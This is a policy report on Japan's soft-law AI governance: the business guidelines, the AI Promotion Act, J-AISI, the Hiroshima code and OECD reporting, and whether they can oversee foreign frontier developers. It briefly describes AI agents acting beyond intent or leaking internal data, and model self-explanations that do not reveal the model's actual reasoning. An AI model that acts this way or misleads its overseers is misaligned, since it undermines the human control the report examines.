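# Japan's voluntary approach to AI governance and whether it can oversee frontier AI

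## What Japan's approach is and what overseeing frontier AI requires

Japan governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through guidance that companies can ignore without legal penalty. Its economy and communications ministries publish the AI Guidelines for Business, a non-binding document for firms that develop, supply or use AI. A 2025 statute, the AI Promotion Act, lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but sets no penalties. A state body, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), evaluates models but has no enforcement powers. Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add binding duties and penalties for providers of advanced AI.

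The most capable models come from a few companies, nearly all of them outside Japan. Defenders and critics of Japan's approach disagree about whether guidance and cooperation give its government any real influence over those companies.

### Frontier AI and Japan's place as a customer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question, whereas a specialised one might only read X-rays. Because the most capable models change over time, lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI need a way to decide which models count. The European Union and several US states use the amount of computation that goes into a model. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) that the EU AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" in general-purpose models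 at 10²⁵ operations or more, while the laws of California and other states start at 10²⁶, ten times higher. Japanese officials have given no number and instead describe the models that worry them by what those models could help someone do, above all carry out a cyberattack or a terrorist attack with chemical, biological or nuclear material.

Few companies can afford the computing power, data and specialist staff needed to build a frontier model. The best-known are the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google. Jiji Press (2026) reported on the November bill outline in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* and wrote that its drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

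Japan has its own AI developers, including Sakana AI, SB Intuitions and the telecoms group NTT. But Watanabe (2025) argues in *AIの現状と課題*, a set of slides that includes personal views, that the country struggles to compete on scale in general-purpose models. Watanabe blames low investment, a shortage of specialists and training data, the Japanese language, a failed policy of concentrating resources on chosen fields, and Japanese caution. Watanabe sees some hope in small models that perform well and in models that learn a region's language and customs.

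Officials share much of this diagnosis. In their July 2026 draft of the second AI Basic Plan, the government's general programme for AI, they conceded that the gap between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened up to 2025 (Cabinet Office, *人工知能基本計画（案）*). They propose concentrating on AI for particular industries and on robots, where Japanese firms hold good data from factories and other workplaces, and avoiding too much dependence on particular countries or companies.

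A government can oversee a developer based in its country by summoning its managers and inspecting its offices. Japan's leverage over foreign developers comes mostly from its large market, which they want to sell to.

### Soft law, hard law and what "voluntary" means

Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and principles that state what a government expects of companies but carry no legal penalty. Hard law consists of legal duties that an authority can enforce through orders, fines or prosecution.

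Japan governs AI through both guidelines and laws. Kyoko Yoshinaga, a legal scholar at Keio University, describes this mix in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025): general guidelines cover AI as a whole, and parliament amends the laws of particular sectors where a risk has become concrete. For example, the Road Traffic Act now permits highly automated driving under certain conditions, and financial law requires high-speed algorithmic traders to register and manage their risks. *中間とりまとめ 概要*, the summary of an interim report by the advisers who did the preparatory work for the AI Promotion Act (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会), also recommends a suitable combination of laws and guidelines. But general-purpose models don't belong to a single sector, and where no sector law applies, Japan has relied mostly on the guidelines.

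The guidelines follow a method called agile governance, in which officials set goals instead of fixed rules, then revise the means of reaching them in a repeated cycle of risk analysis, design, operation and evaluation. The Cabinet Office's draft plan calls this attitude "permanent beta", after software that its makers never treat as finished. Agile governance doesn't require soft law, since a ministry could in principle revise binding rules quickly too. In Japan the two go together because legislation is rigid and hard to revise quickly, according to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a white paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

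CSIS also gives a cultural reason for the preference. It argues that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about a future AI that threatens humanity, so there has been almost no debate about strict rules in advance. However, the Cabinet Office writes in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, its web page on the AI Promotion Act, that many people in Japan feel uneasy about the risks of AI. The two claims may concern different fears, since a person can be unconcerned about a machine takeover and still dislike deepfakes and fraud.

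Commentators call the whole arrangement voluntary, and the word covers three different situations.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary in the plainest sense, because a company that disregards them breaks no law.

The AI Promotion Act requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, but a company that breaches this duty faces no penalty under the act. One Asia Lawyers, in *日本の AI 法制* (2026), count 28 articles in the law and find no penalty in any of them. They also find that only Article 7, which contains the duty to cooperate, in substance addresses companies.

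Finally, a company may cooperate to avoid something worse. Yoshinaga says Japanese firms often comply because they know that ignoring a guideline could damage their reputation, lose them government support or bring stricter regulation later.

If a developer behaves well while a penalty bill is under discussion, that is weak evidence of how it would behave if no bill were expected. Such a bill has been under discussion since November 2026, so this applies to every frontier developer that deals with the Japanese government.

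### The actors and the main dates

The Cabinet Office coordinates AI policy across the government. The AI Strategy Headquarters sits above the individual ministries. The prime minister leads it, and every cabinet minister is a member (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について*, 2025). Two ministries are responsible for the guidelines. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) focuses on industrial innovation, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) wrote most of the early AI principles. J-AISI is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. Expert panels advise all of these bodies. The Cabinet Office's minutes of one panel's April 2026 meeting, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回） 議事概要*, list professors, partners in two law firms, executives from companies such as Sakana AI, and the head of J-AISI.

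| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2019 | The government adopts the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a short non-binding statement of values | Cabinet Office |
| May 2023 | Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launches the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit | Yoshinaga |
| February 2024 | The government founds J-AISI, following the British and American institutes | CSIS |
| April 2024 | METI and MIC publish version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business | Yoshinaga |
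| 28 May 2025 | The Diet, Japan's parliament, passes the AI Promotion Act | Cabinet Office |
| 1 September 2025 | The act takes full effect, including its provisions on the AI Strategy Headquarters | Cabinet Office |
| 14 July 2026 | The cabinet adopts the second AI Basic Plan, with a commitment to keep reviewing the law | One Asia Lawyers |
| 27 November 2026 | A government panel outlines a bill with binding duties and penalties | Jiji Press |

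Only eighteen months separate the passage of the law from the outline of a bill to stiffen it.

### Four tests of oversight

A government can publish excellent principles without knowing what AI developers are doing. Four practical tests help distinguish oversight from publishing expectations. They cover information, independent evaluation, correction and reach.

To oversee frontier AI, the government needs to learn of a serious incident within days, because a report that arrives a year later will not help anyone contain the damage. The developer usually knows first what its model did and who misused it. Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act provides for the state to gather information and analyse harmful cases. In November 2026, however, the Cabinet Office working group reviewing the law recorded that some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under that article, according to 日本時事新聞.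 The group named neither the businesses nor the inquiries, so nobody outside the government can tell how often this happens or whether any frontier developer was involved.

Overseeing frontier AI requires someone independent of the developer who can test, for example, whether a new model would help an attacker break into a power company's network. If officials have only the developer's own test results, they are taking its word. Independent evaluation needs access to the model, enough computing power, and people with the skills to test it. Expertise is a particular difficulty in Japan. CSIS reports that METI and MIC are the only ministries with any expertise in AI technology, and that theirs is limited, while the Cabinet Office borrows most of its staff from those two for short periods. In the draft plan, the Cabinet Office itself called for drastically strengthening J-AISI and recruiting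 more technical specialists, which suggests that officials thought the existing capacity was insufficient.

The test of correction is whether, after an evaluator finds that a model's safeguards fail, an official can get the developer to repair them before it goes on selling the service, even if the repair is expensive. Cheap repairs are weak evidence of this, because most companies will fix an embarrassing fault when someone points it out. The hard case is a developer that disagrees about the danger, or agrees but would still rather not lose a month to a competitor. Public criticism and the loss of large customers can lead to correction, as legal orders can, and a fair assessment has to count them.

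The test of reach is whether a demand from Tokyo would have any effect on a company whose engineers, models and servers are all in California. It bears on the other three tests because most frontier developers are abroad. The working group wrote that foreign AI services should "naturally" fall under the new rules once people in Japan use them to a certain extent. But enforcing a law against a foreign company is harder than putting the company within its scope, because the state needs something it can act on, such as a local subsidiary, assets in the country or access to Japanese customers. The Japanese developer SB Intuitions told the working group that if rules do not reach providers abroad, the burden falls on the domestic firms that follow them.

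Law and practice can differ on each of the four tests. A developer may hand over a model for testing even though no statute requires it, and a ministry may hold a power it never uses. Both count as evidence, but cooperation that a company can withdraw gives weaker assurance than a power officials have shown they can use.

### The case for soft law and the case against it

Defenders of Japan's approach argue that AI changes faster than a parliament can legislate, that officials need the expertise of the companies they are trying to guide, and that detailed rules would hold back a technology Japan badly needs because it is short of workers. In November 2026, Google similarly advised the working group against rigid regulation of frontier AI and against duties that apply before a company releases a model.

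Critics answer that a guideline gives the government no leverage when it is most needed, which is when a safety measure would cost a developer money or make it lose its lead over a competitor. Anthropic, a frontier developer, told the same working group that companies' voluntary efforts were "insufficient", and it supported clear rules and government supervision limited to developers of the most advanced models.

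Much of the disagreement is about whether the pressures that work on Japanese companies also work on foreign ones. Yoshinaga makes the best case that they work in Japan. She argues that ministries and industry have dealt with each other for decades, that leading firms feel committed to the guidelines because they sit on the commissions that write them, and that managers fear disgrace more than fines. She gives no compliance rates to support this account of Japanese business culture. It also depends on long relationships, which a developer in San Francisco may not have with METI. Yoshinaga responds that foreign firms could also face restrictions on their operations or tighter oversight if they ignored the guidelines. That is plausible, but restrictions need a legal basis, so this part of her case for voluntary guidelines depends on the possibility of binding law. She acknowledges that the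 model rests on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger regulation if those fail to secure responsible conduct.

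## How the guidelines are written, used and revised

METI developed the method behind the AI Guidelines for Business before generative AI became a policy problem. In 2019 it set up a Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0. "Society 5.0" is the Japanese government's name for a society in which digital systems and the physical world merge, for example when software drives cars or balances a power grid. According to METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022), the group used a series called "Governance Innovation" to argue in July 2020 that such a society needs a new model of governance, to propose agile governance in July 2021, and to address practical matters such as incentives for companies in August 2022.

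The group mainly argued that a government can no longer make the rules, monitor companies and enforce the rules by itself, one industry at a time. METI (2021) called for a "horizontal" model in which companies, communities and individuals share that work and focus on goals. Hiroki Habuka, who presented the reports for METI, said the older, vertical model only works if society is simple and predictable enough for one body to prescribe the right rules.

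Agile governance was meant to carry legal consequences. By February 2023 the study group was drafting a further report, which members described as an attempt to reform regulation, sanctions and liability together (METI, *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第19回 議事録*, 2023). They admitted that the earlier reports had not dealt properly with how to comply with and enforce rules that keep changing. The draft proposed strict liability, under which whoever developed or supplied part of a system would compensate the people it harmed, whatever the reason. Companies that had made proper efforts to control their systems could expect to pay less compensation or face lighter sanctions. One member objected that courts would still have to work out what caused the harm, so judges' limited technical knowledge would remain a problem.

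The AI Guidelines for Business, published fourteen months later, adopted the cycle but not the sanctions or strict liability, which ministries cannot create through a guideline. METI published a guide to civil liability for AI in April 2026, but One Asia Lawyers describe it as an interpretation of existing law. Critics who complain that the guidelines lack consequences therefore want something the designers of agile governance also wanted.

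### The cycle, step by step

An organisation that follows agile governance starts with environment and risk analysis, in which it looks at the technology, the law and public expectations, and asks what could go wrong. It then sets goals, including how much risk it will accept. During system design, it chooses the safeguards, procedures and responsible people that should achieve those goals. It operates the system, keeps records and evaluates the results. It also explains to outsiders what it is doing and why, ideally throughout the process.

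These steps form two loops. According to a presentation transcribed on SayIt, the inner loop is the "plan-do-check-act" routine from business management, in which a company keeps adjusting its system to meet a fixed goal. The outer loop goes back to the risk analysis and the goals, because both can become outdated.

Suppose a bank wants its customer chatbot to get no more than one in a thousand questions wrong. Staff review conversations each month and correct the weak spots, which is the inner loop. If customers then start asking the chatbot where to invest their savings, the accuracy target is no longer enough, because a correct answer may still be bad advice. The bank has to go through the outer loop and decide whether the chatbot should discuss investments.

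The designers wanted every participant, including the government, to run such cycles. But each company identifies its own risks, decides which are acceptable and judges its own performance. Outsiders can check that judgement only if the company explains itself honestly and in enough detail.

### What the ministries expect of each company

The guidelines consist of a main document and nine appendices. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) explains that the main document covers why companies should govern AI and what they should do, while the appendices cover how to do it, with checklists, case studies and advice on contracts. METI and MIC based the guidelines on values such as human dignity and on ten principles that apply across industries, including safety, fairness and privacy. They then divided companies into three groups by role.

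| Role | Typical activity | Examples of what the ministries expect |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Trains or fine-tunes a model | Use suitable training data, consider harm to people, property and the environment, and look for bias in data and algorithms |
| AI provider | Builds a model into a product or service | Reduce risks in the finished service, set guardrails, and restrict the tools and data the system can reach |
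| AI business user | Uses the service at work | Stay within the intended use, watch for bias in inputs, and review what autonomous systems have done |

A company can have more than one role. If it fine-tunes someone else's model and sells the result, it is both a developer and a provider. A frontier company that trains a model and offers it as a chatbot is also both.

The guidelines include additional items for developers of advanced AI, which the ministries took largely from the Hiroshima code of conduct. These items appear in the second and third parts of the main document, the appendix for developers and the checklist. A frontier developer is therefore expected to do more than a maker of translation software, but it faces no heavier consequences if it ignores those expectations.

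### What the revisions changed

The two ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and have revised them every March since the first version. Each ministry has its own expert panel. J-AISI and a contractor, the consultancy PwC, support the work, and a senior MIC panel approves the result (MIC, *令和７年度の活動について*, 2026).

Version 1.1 came out on 28 March 2025. It still had no definition of an AI agent, and it classed discriminatory output as a technical risk. Version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, added a definition and moved discriminatory output to the ethical and legal risks. The ministries explain in *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026) that they moved it because whether an output is discriminatory depends on legal and ethical judgement.

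The changes on agents matter more for frontier AI. Version 1.2 defines an AI agent as an AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. A chatbot might suggest a hotel, whereas an agent could book and pay for it. The ministries added warnings that an agent may do something nobody intended, send internal data to outsiders, give attackers more ways in, or become so complex that it is hard to control. They recommend keeping a human involved in decisions, giving the agent only the permissions and data it needs, and checking its activity records regularly.

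They also warn developers not to rely on a language model's explanations of its own decisions, on the grounds that these are plausible justifications and do not reveal the model's internal logic. This is probably the most important sentence in the revision for anyone who hopes to supervise agents by reading their explanations.

Other changes assign developers the job of fine-tuning a model so that it behaves as people intend, and providers the job of putting guardrails and safe instructions around the finished product. The ministries also added case studies of IBM and Amazon Web Services, a draft handbook for beginners and a chatbot that answers questions about the guidelines.

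The revision shows how quickly soft law can respond and where it lags. MIC's advisers discussed the final draft on 12 March 2026, less than three weeks before publication (MIC, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要*, 2026). One adviser, Hiroshi Nakagawa, pointed out that the OECD had just distinguished single agents from "agentic AI", in which several agents divide a large task among themselves. The chair, Osamu Sudo, expected agentic AI to need a serious response within the year. But the ministries mentioned it only briefly and left the definition for a later revision, so companies will wait until at least March 2027 for one.

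MIC has since conceded that the new advice on agents is basic and that the ministries added it to older text without a clear structure, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). For the 2027 version, officials are considering separate advice for developers, providers and users on limiting an agent's permissions and stopping it when it behaves abnormally. A yearly revision is fast compared with most legislation but slow compared with a developer that releases several models a year.

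### A dangerous finding before release

In a hypothetical case, a foreign developer's testers discover, a month before release, that a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that power companies use. The table shows what a developer following the agile cycle in good faith might do at each step, and what people outside the company could notice.

| Step | Inside the company | Outside the company |
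|---|---|---|
| Environment and risk analysis | Testers find the ability and report it to managers | Nobody knows, unless the company has invited outside testers |
| Goal setting | Managers decide how much help to an attacker they will accept | Nobody can object to a limit they have not seen |
| System design | Engineers train the model to refuse, restrict access or delay the release | Customers with early access may notice restrictions without learning the reason |
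| Operation | The company releases the model | Providers, users, security researchers and attackers can all try it |
| Evaluation | Staff study blocked requests and signs of misuse | Victims may notice attacks, but can rarely tell which model helped |
| Outside explanation | The company publishes a safety report | Anyone can object, using the facts the company chose to publish |

The most important decision comes at the second step, when managers set the limit. A cautious company might refuse to release any model that gives an attacker substantial help. Another might accept the risk because it believes defenders will benefit more than attackers. Both could say they had analysed the risk, set a goal and designed safeguards to meet it. The ministries recommend ranking risks by size and likelihood, but their advice contains no number or named capability that would show the second company had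 accepted too much risk.

Outsiders get their first real chance to object at the fourth step, after release. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that gives poor travel advice, because the developer can correct it the following week, but it is much less acceptable for a model that could help attackers. If the safeguards fail, attackers may have broken into a power company before the evaluation begins, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back.

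After a serious attack, a responsible developer would return to the outer loop and lower the level of risk it accepts. Japanese officials can urge it to do so under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, and could ask for early access through J-AISI. But under the guidelines the developer can refuse outside testers, keep its findings to itself and leave its accepted level of risk unchanged.

A Japanese provider that builds the model into its own product can add guardrails, as the ministries recommend, but those cover only its own customers, and it may lack the information to choose the right ones. NTT Data, a large Japanese IT services provider, told the government in early 2025 that the law should require developers to give providers certain information, because providers otherwise could not account for their own services (Cabinet Office, 2025). This request carries some weight because NTT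 Data otherwise preferred voluntary arrangements.

### Who takes part in writing the rules

Agile governance is based on the premise that no single body knows enough, so it depends on many kinds of people taking part. In Japan, companies and professors are well represented and individual citizens can comment in large numbers, but consumer organisations have hardly any seats.

The Cabinet Office's expert panel on AI strategy first met on 19 September 2025. The minutes list sixteen members present. Seven came from companies, including Sakana AI, Sony and NEC, five were academics, two were partners in law firms and two came from public or international bodies. None represented a consumer organisation or worked for a foreign frontier developer. The minister for AI strategy, Minoru Kiuchi, noted at the meeting that many members had already served on the bodies that prepared the AI Promotion Act,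 including the 2024 study group.

Although consumers had no seat, some members raised the public's concerns. Yuko Harayama, who heads an international AI expert centre in Tokyo, urged the government to protect teenagers before AI caused irreversible harm. Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, wanted a concrete code of conduct for developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built, and suggested the Hiroshima and EU codes as references. But these members were not accountable to consumers as a consumer organisation's delegate would be.

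The public had its main chance to comment between 27 December 2024 and 23 January 2025, when the Cabinet Office consulted on the draft report that led to the AI Promotion Act. It received 4,557 comments, of which 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations. The organisations listed include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and one association of consumer advisers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

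The section on laws and soft law drew 975 comments from individuals, more than any other section. The Cabinet Office summarised the main view among individuals as a demand for regulation with penalties, because existing laws and guidelines were not enough. Many worried about deepfakes or AI companies copying creative work without permission. Organisations mostly asked for clear definitions, international consistency and limits on investigations and certification. The individuals' comments show that officials heard the case for penalties well before the law passed, but they do not measure public opinion, because the individuals had chosen to write in.

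In response, the Cabinet Office added that the government would consider guidance on reducing inappropriate outputs, disclosing a system's risks and making training data suitably transparent. It also gave examples of criminal laws that already cover the misuse of AI, and corrected several errors of wording and fact. It did not adopt the demand for penalties. It replied to most comments that it had noted the opinion and expected it to inform later policy.

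Two of the comments it noted in this way bear directly on the oversight of frontier AI. SoftBank warned that some foreign companies might weigh the penalties against the profits and move into legal grey areas, and asked for the same regulation at home and abroad. The electronics industry association JEITA criticised the draft for treating Japanese companies' respect for the law as a reason to choose soft law, since foreign companies supply much of the generative AI that people in Japan use. JEITA added that many foreign firms have higher ethical standards than Japanese ones.

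The consultation also showed that companies can use voluntary guidelines to argue against stricter rules. Google argued that any new government guidance should avoid fine detail, because detailed guidelines for business already existed. Amazon and several industry groups also asked the government not to duplicate them. Avoiding duplication may be sensible, since overlapping documents confuse small firms.

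Outsiders have had less access to the current revision. In August 2026 the ministries created a working group to review the ten pages on AI risks in the guidelines' appendix. Nakagawa chairs the group, and the other eight members are a lawyer, six people from Ubie, SoftBank, Rakuten, Tokio Marine, ugo and Deloitte Tohmatsu, and the head of the secretariat of a group concerned with technology and old age, who comes closest to representing consumers.

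日本時事新聞 found that the secretariat had withheld its explanatory papers at all three meetings, on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October. The published summaries record that members held a discussion but not what they said. The group's rules make meetings and papers public in principle, with exceptions for cases such as harm to someone's interests. The group's records page gives no reason for the secrecy.

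Keeping a draft private can let members speak more freely and keep companies from treating an unfinished list of risks as official. However, the list shapes what companies look for in the first step of the cycle. If it leaves out a danger particular to frontier models, outside researchers cannot point that out until they see a draft. The ministries plan to publish the finished version in late March 2027.

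### How many firms know and use the guidelines

MIC's *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケート・ヒアリングの結果 概要* (2025) reports that 79% of responding businesses were aware of the guidelines. Such figures are a poor guide to Japanese business as a whole because of how MIC finds its respondents.

For a survey in October 2024, the ministry asked three associations with many AI developers, providers and users to pass a questionnaire to their members, and aimed for about 50 replies (MIC, *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果*, 2024). The sample was not random, and more replies from the same associations would not remove the bias. Even with a random sample of 50, a result of 79% would have a margin of error of about eleven percentage points either way. A year later, the ministry surveyed businesses through five associations, one of them devoted to AI governance (MIC, *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果 概要*, 2026).

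At the March 2026 meeting, Jitsuzumi, one of MIC's advisers, said that the survey had mainly reached companies to which the ministries send the guidelines directly. Jitsuzumi argued that all of those companies should be using the guidelines, so the ministry should present the results as a sign of unfinished work. An MIC official agreed that surveying IT-related associations had raised the awareness figure, and said the next survey might include other industries. MIC also surveyed local governments, which knew the guidelines less well than businesses did.

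Even a company that knows the guidelines well can hardly manage the risks of AI systems it is unaware of. At the same meeting, a member named Sakuma reported a survey by the AI Governance Association, an industry group, which approached 115 member companies and received 47 valid replies. About 90% of respondents could not tell whether their suppliers and business partners were using AI. The firms that did most about governance were also the most aware of what they could not see, so the guidelines may well help careful companies recognise gaps.

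These surveys cover what members of Japanese associations know and how they organise themselves, not what frontier developers do. Showing that the Japanese guidelines affected a frontier developer would require a case in which it tested more thoroughly, delayed a release or changed a safeguard because of them. The case studies in version 1.2 include no such case. IBM describes its Responsible Technology Board, and Amazon Web Services describes its certification under an international standard for AI management. Both are part of how these companies govern AI internationally, and they would probably exist without Japan's guidelines.

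### Whether contracts, procurement and directors' duties give the guidelines force

Lawyers in Japan often reject the claim that the guidelines have no force. Inoue and Kamata (2025) argue in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* that the guidelines may influence courts, government purchasing and investors' assessments. In this view, a voluntary text gains force when someone with power over a company adopts it as a standard. Its effect on a foreign frontier developer depends on who has that power.

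The simplest way to make the guidelines binding is through contracts. A customer can copy items from the ministries' checklist into a purchase agreement, which legally obliges the supplier to follow them. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives an example from farming. The agriculture ministry has its own guidelines on AI and data contracts, and when farmers buy smart equipment with public subsidies, their service contracts have to comply with them.

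This works because the state is paying and the supplier needs the sale. A Japanese company that buys access to a frontier model usually has less bargaining power, since few developers offer a comparable product and most customers accept standard terms. Even a large bank that negotiates better terms will mainly protect itself, for instance by keeping its data out of training. In the cyberattack example, the likely victim is a power company that may have no contract with the developer, and the attacker has no reason to enforce the guidelines.

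The government has more bargaining power when it buys AI. The Digital Agency, which runs the state's shared IT, has a guideline for buying generative AI, with check sheets for procurement and for contracts. In March 2026 it proposed extending the guideline to more kinds of generative AI (Digital Agency, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案*, 2026). Sudo told MIC's advisers that about 180,000 national civil servants would use Gennai, the government's shared generative AI system. A frontier developer might accept demanding conditions to supply that many people.

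The government could, for example, refuse to buy a model unless the developer shared its cybersecurity tests. This would give the government real influence without requiring a new penalty. But the developer could decline and keep selling to everyone else in Japan, so the value of the contract limits what the government can ask. A developer that expects to lose more from a delayed release than from a lost government customer would have a commercial reason to refuse the condition.

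The guidelines could also matter in court after an accident. Japan's Civil Code does not define negligence, so judges compare a defendant's conduct with what society generally expects. Two of MIC's advisers, Kozuka and Susumu Hirano, argued in March 2026 that the steps set out for developers could become that standard. A developer could then show that it took proper care by showing that it had followed them, and would be harder to defend if it had ignored them. Hirano acknowledged that there are few precedents in the field, so this remains a prediction.

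A foreign developer could face such a claim too, but it would be hard to win. The power company would need to show that a Japanese court had jurisdiction, identify the model the attackers used, and prove that the developer's carelessness, and not only the attackers' crime, caused the damage. It might then have to enforce the judgment abroad. The prospect of liability may still make a developer more careful, but it does not let officials stop a release, because courts award damages after the harm has happened.

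Directors' duties depend even more on where a company is based. Inoue and Kamata stress that the ministries want senior managers to take responsibility for AI as they do for cybersecurity. Directors of a Japanese company owe it a duty of care, and shareholders could argue that a board breached that duty by ignoring well-known official guidance. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the Cabinet Office's panel, suggested going further by reflecting AI governance in the Corporate Governance Code, which listed companies in Japan must follow or explain why they do not. Neither approach would apply to the board of an American developer, whose directors owe their duties under the law of the state where it is incorporated. Directors of its Japanese subsidiary do owe duties under Japanese law, but they are unlikely to decide when the parent company releases a model.

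In June 2023 Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, publicly warned OpenAI about shortcomings in transparency and safeguards. Inoue and Kamata note that the warning was not legally binding and that, by July 2025, the commission had issued no further public warnings and taken no specific enforcement action. The commission was acting under a privacy statute, though, while the ministries responsible for the AI Guidelines for Business have no such statute to rely on when they ask a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities.

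## How developers report under the Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's domestic guidelines have an international counterpart, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan secured agreement on the code during its 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that includes the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and the G7's digital ministers issued a joint statement that September. In October the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a code of conduct with more detailed advice based on those principles. In December the ministers endorsed a wider package, which included principles for everyone who designs, supplies or uses AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the package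 as the first on human-centred AI policy that the G7's leaders had agreed on.

The governments probably agreed so quickly because the code is voluntary and resembles promises that leading American companies had already made. The American developer Inflection AI, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, praised the code for building on the commitments companies had made at the White House that July and for extending them beyond the United States.

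### What the code covers

CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a think tank's reference page, summarizes the code's 11 actions. Four are meant to keep a model from doing harm. Developers should look for risks before release, watch for vulnerabilities afterwards, keep their systems secure, and set up internal governance to manage this work. Two more are about openness. Developers should report publicly on their systems and share information with others. Another two protect people outside the company by marking AI-generated content and putting safeguards on the data that goes into a model. The remaining three serve the public good through safety research, work on global problems, and help with technical standards.

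The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to follow these actions "in line with a risk-based approach", which means making more effort where the danger is greater. Each developer judges the danger for itself, as it does under Japan's guidelines. In the earlier cyberattack example, the company that refuses to release the model and the company that accepts the risk could both endorse the code.

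### From questionnaire to publication

A company's endorsement of the code does not show whether the company follows it. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 therefore asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor the code's use. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 wanted to monitor voluntary use of the code, not to enforce it. The OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025 and replaced the first questionnaire with version 2.0 on 28 May 2026.

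A company can file a report if it is based in an OECD member country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (another intergovernmental group), or in a country that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. These conditions are narrower than the code's political support. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose governments back the principles, has 57 countries and one region as members. But Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that the conditions shut out organisations from 13 of those countries, including Indonesia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. (Three of the 13 are EU members whose companies may qualify after all.)

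The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven areas, from risk evaluation to the labelling of AI-generated content, and companies could answer at any length. In version 2.0, a company first states whether it develops models, builds applications or uses AI systems, then ticks boxes and adds explanations.

Several questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* concern central issues in frontier oversight. The OECD asks how a company decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable", who can authorize a model's release, and what evidence and safeguards that person needs first. It asks whether outside experts attack the model to find weaknesses and whether a national AI safety institute takes part. It also asks what controls a company places on AI agents, such as a way to interrupt them. A full answer to the first question would disclose the limit that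 managers in the cyberattack example set in private. However, a company without formal thresholds may describe its general policies instead.

The company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then checks that the company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. Officials may request further information in private but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the trial rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

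The OECD publishes every report in full on its AI website. Companies that also commit to the code appear with their logos under the "HAIP Brand", short for Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD states that this listing does not endorse a company's practices or certify that the company complies with the code.

Reports are due every year. Under the trial rules, the OECD can remove a company from the brand page if it goes more than a year without filing a new report, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers, or acts against what it reported. The OECD does not look for inaccurate answers or for conduct that contradicts a report, so someone else would have to discover them. A company that is removed would lose only a logo. Developers that never file face no penalty, and a company that answers vaguely keeps its place as long as it leaves no question blank.

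### Which developers have filed

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Many companies filed in both years, so the reports come from about 44 organisations. The organisations are based in only 11 countries, a small share of the Friends Group.

The total is also a poor measure of participation by frontier AI developers, because the OECD designed version 2.0 to attract small firms and companies that use AI without building models. Ten of the 19 newcomers in 2026 are French, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. A preparatory school in South Korea has filed twice. The table shows the reporting status of the best-known model developers, with page counts that Bogen and colleagues compiled for the 2025 reports.

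| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report, by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April, 30 pages | Yes |
| Anthropic | April, 10 pages | Yes |
| Microsoft | April, 60 pages | Yes |
| Google | April, 28 pages | Probably |
| Amazon | October, 23 pages | No |
| Cohere (Canada) | No | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

No Chinese developer has filed. The absence of Meta and Mistral is awkward for the OECD, because both helped to design the framework.

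The framework has still reached foreign developers more effectively than Japan's domestic guidelines have. Leading American companies have answered detailed questions about a code that began as a Japanese initiative, and at least three of them reported again a year later. But participation is voluntary, and the framework gives Japan no way to require xAI or Meta to take part.

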